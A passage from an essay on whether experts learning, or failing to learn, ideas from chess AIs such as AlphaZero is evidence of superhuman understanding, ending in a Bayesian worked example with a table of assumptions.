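Other networks play far better without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the Leela Chess Zero project that plays at grandmaster level from its policy alone. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) rates the best networks of this kind at up to human master strength, but notes that such ratings depend on the opponents. Better networks also help engines that search. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that versions of Leela with an improved network won several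 elite computer tournaments that included Stockfish, usually considered the strongest engine.

Grandmasters reach their level partly by calculating, which BT4 does not do explicitly. BT4's immediate judgement of a position may therefore be better than any human's, although its 15 layers could do some calculation. So a modern chess engine probably has an advantage in knowledge as well as computing power, and the balance between the two will differ from one position to the next. An expert's improvement is much more indirect evidence about that balance.

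### What recall and reliance leave open

Suppose Anna memorises a hundred of the engine's moves and then wins more games from those positions. The engine's moves were evidently better than the ones she used to play. We have to judge this by her game results, because if the engine grades her moves, she will score well even where the engine is wrong.

Anna would have memorised the same hundred moves whether the engine had searched a billion positions, recognised a pattern in an instant, or relayed the moves of a stronger human player. Her success therefore does not show how the answers were found. People can also memorise lines from an endgame tablebase, which contains no ideas about chess.

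Clara's reliance, if warranted, shows that the AI has a good record in the kind of position she asks about. Breaking down that record can hint at the source of the AI's advantage. If the engine's advice after one second is nearly as good as its advice after ten minutes, further search adds little. If its advice is much better than a grandmaster's in sharp positions but no better in quiet ones, the advantage probably lies in calculation. But these comparisons test the engine, and anyone could make them without Clara. Her reliance, even if warranted, is equally compatible with all three sources.

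### From a learned concept to a higher kind of mind

When Boris plays better in new positions, this also shows that his play was missing something useful that he was able to learn. If he is one of the best players in the world, expert practice in general was probably missing it too. But his improvement doesn't show that the AI understands chess in a qualitatively superior way.

The definition of quality superintelligence already counts against that step, since it concerns tasks that humans can't do in practice. Once Boris uses the idea alone at the board, a human can use it, so successful transfer is evidence that the idea isn't beyond people. At most, finding it was beyond them, though they may only have needed more time.

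Boris may also have learned a principle that the AI never had. An incident from Deep Blue's 1997 match against Kasparov shows how this could happen. Foo (2014) interviewed Murray Campbell, one of the machine's engineers, in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue was losing when it dropped the move it had been calculating and played a very bad one. Campbell says a bug made it choose a move at random. He also heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic behind the move. If they had come up with an idea that won games, they would have learned a real concept and credited it to Deep Blue, which had no concept behind the move.

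Campbell's theory is that the move led Kasparov to overestimate Deep Blue and resign the second game in a position he could have drawn. Through an aide, Kasparov called this ridiculous and said the move had no effect on him.

The players in the grandmaster study saw only AlphaZero's moves, which were not random, and had to come up with the ideas behind them themselves. Schut and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what the examples of a concept have in common for AlphaZero. A player could have formed an idea from the same solutions that was different from AlphaZero's but equally useful.

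*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether people understand a machine concept by having them predict its value for new inputs. It defines a machine concept as a property whose value some function of the machine determines for every input. Boris could predict which of two unfamiliar lines scores higher on AlphaZero's concept vector. If he finds the right move in 75% of new positions but predicts the vector's scores no better than chance, he has learned something valuable, but not AlphaZero's concept. The grandmaster study tested only the choice of moves.

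Even when the machine did have the principle, speed may have been its only advantage in finding it. In the experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, the machine's neural network had layers of only 15 units. Like a person starting the game, it could see only the links leading out of its current position, and it did no explicit planning. But the machine could practise on 1,000 networks of points in the five minutes a person took to practise on six. At first it settled on taking immediate gains, as nearly all the people did, and it found the better strategy only after further training.

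Brinkmann and colleagues also isolated this advantage in a simulation where machines differed from humans only in discovering strategies at 1,000 times the rate. When a strategy was hard for humans to discover but not too hard to pass on, populations that had started with three machines were still earning more in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. The effect disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the best performer of the previous generation. In this model, machines with no higher form of thought still left humans with a lasting new principle.

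A teacher can even be worse than its pupil. The adversary that taught Pelrine how to beat KataGo loses to human amateurs. The chess computers that people bought in the 1970s and 1980s were also far from superhuman, but they made players better. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used the gradual spread of these machines to estimate their effect, with data on over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. Players improved mainly because the computers stood in for human training partners, who were scarce. The computers were an imperfect substitute, and players did not learn quite the same things from them. An expert's progress after working with a machine therefore does not establish that the machine is the stronger player.

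Finally, experts can have reasons for not using an idea that have little to do with intelligence. Schut and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, whereas people play to beat other people, who get tired and run short of time. A plan that needs ten exact moves in a row may be correct but a poor choice for a human with five minutes left, so grandmasters could have known such a plan for years and had good reasons not to use it.

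A transferred concept usually shows, at most, a gap in human knowledge that people can fill. Finding such gaps is important, and Schut and colleagues set out to do so, but such a gap isn't evidence that the AI belongs to a different class of mind.

### When nothing transfers

A failed lesson doesn't prove that people can't fill the gap between them and the AI, even if a learned concept marks a gap that they can. The pupil may have failed because the concept is beyond human grasp, because the teaching was poor, or because there was no concept to learn.

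People can fail to learn a concept because it was taught poorly, even when they are capable of understanding it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes three grades of machine learning that Donald Michie proposed. A weak learner only gets better at predicting. A strong learner also puts what it has learned into explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong learner communicates it so that people can use it. Muggleton and colleagues tested for ultra-strong learning in 2018 with a concept about relations between things. People could not reliably work out the concept from examples, but they could apply it to new cases when given a definition that a program had found. If the experiment had tested only learning from examples, it would have wrongly suggested that people couldn't understand the concept.

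The four grandmasters had only examples to learn from, and limited time to study them. Schut and colleagues suggest that they might have learned more with more time, or if they could have tried out moves against AlphaZero and seen its replies. The researchers had also chosen the concepts by testing whether another network could learn them, and a concept that is easy for a network may be hard for a person. For the same reason, the 97.6% of candidate concepts that failed this test can't be assumed to be superhuman. Many may have fitted only a single position or been of little use to anyone.

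There may also be nothing to learn beyond the individual answers. In some positions the best move depends on a long calculation that no general rule can replace. Roycroft's failure to master two bishops against a knight could mean that the ending has a principle he didn't find, or that it has no principle short enough to help.

The evidence for concepts beyond human grasp is ambiguous. Lomasov and colleagues found that simple classifiers could detect human concepts in the early layers of a chess network with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to the network's strength, accuracy fell to between 50% and 65%. The researchers describe this change as a drift towards "alien representations", but low accuracy doesn't show what has replaced the human concepts. The deeper layers could hold principles that nobody has thought of, or they could have discarded a description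 of the board that the network no longer needs once it is close to choosing a move.

People may also fail to learn a lesson only because it is long, like the exact sequences of moves in Brinkmann and colleagues' pilot experiments. Most people can't memorize a list of 300 moves, but such a list doesn't involve a higher form of thought. The same may be true of a network that adds up hundreds of faint cues in a retina. An ophthalmologist could follow each step of the sum on paper and still be unable to do it at a glance.

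Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as an example of a discovery that people can't learn, because it has not given scientists new intuitions about how proteins fold. They add "yet" in brackets, which seems wise. To show that biologists can't learn what AlphaFold has learned, somebody would first have to extract a principle from it and seriously try to teach it to them.

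### How far one test should change our minds

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a success or a failure can tell us. Suppose an AI beats experts in a certain type of position, and we consider three explanations equally likely:

- It only searches more.
- It has a new principle that people can grasp.
- It has a new principle that people can't grasp.

Suppose experts study the AI's play and then take an unaided test on new positions. We estimate a 0.2 probability that they would improve if the AI is better only because it searches more, since search can expose principles too. If the AI uses a principle that the experts can grasp, the probability is only 0.6, because lessons often fail. If they can't grasp the principle, the probability is 0.05 rather than zero, since they might still pick up a useful by-product.

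Bayes' rule says to multiply the starting probability of each explanation by the chance it gives to what happened, and then divide by the sum of the three products. The starting probabilities are equal here, so they cancel out. If the experts improve, the probability of a graspable principle becomes

0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6 + 0.05) ≈ 0.71

while more search falls to 0.24 and an ungraspable principle to 0.06. If they don't improve, the chances to compare are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.95, which give 0.37 for more search, 0.19 for a graspable principle and 0.44 for an ungraspable one.

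Success therefore identifies one explanation fairly well, while failure mostly counts against that explanation and does little to distinguish the other two. "More search" and "ungraspable principle" were equally likely before the test, and after a failure their probabilities are 0.37 and 0.44. Experts' failure to learn an AI's ideas is therefore weak evidence that those ideas are beyond human understanding.

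All of this depends on the assumed chances. The table gives the results for some other assumptions, with more search first, then a graspable principle, then an ungraspable one.

| Assumption | Chance of improvement | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.20, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.24, 0.71, 0.06 | 0.37, 0.19, 0.44 |
| Search often exposes principles | 0.50, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.43, 0.52, 0.04 | 0.27, 0.22, 0.51 |
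| Lessons work half as often | 0.10, 0.30, 0.025 | 0.24, 0.71, 0.06 | 0.35, 0.27, 0.38 |
| Scores often rise without learning | 0.44, 0.72, 0.335 | 0.29, 0.48, 0.22 | 0.37, 0.19, 0.44 |

If search often exposes principles that people can learn, then people's success in learning from a machine is very weak evidence that the machine has new knowledge rather than only calculating. Brinkmann and colleagues' results are a reason to take seriously the possibility that search often does this, at least for simple strategies.

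Poor teaching makes a failure less informative. If lessons work half as often under every explanation, a failure leaves all three explanations close to the one third they started with. A success is exactly as informative as before, because the three chances of success keep the same proportions. Lenient testing makes a success much less informative, because experts who have learned nothing still have a 30% chance of a higher score, as the last row shows. A failure is then exactly as informative as before.

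The grandmaster study probably had both problems, since it taught each concept with four worked examples and had no control group. If we halve the chances of success to account for weak lessons, then add the 30% chance of improvement without learning, a success raises the probability of a graspable principle only from 0.33 to 0.43. A control group would help more than further successes, which could all be due to practice or to players generally expecting strange moves.
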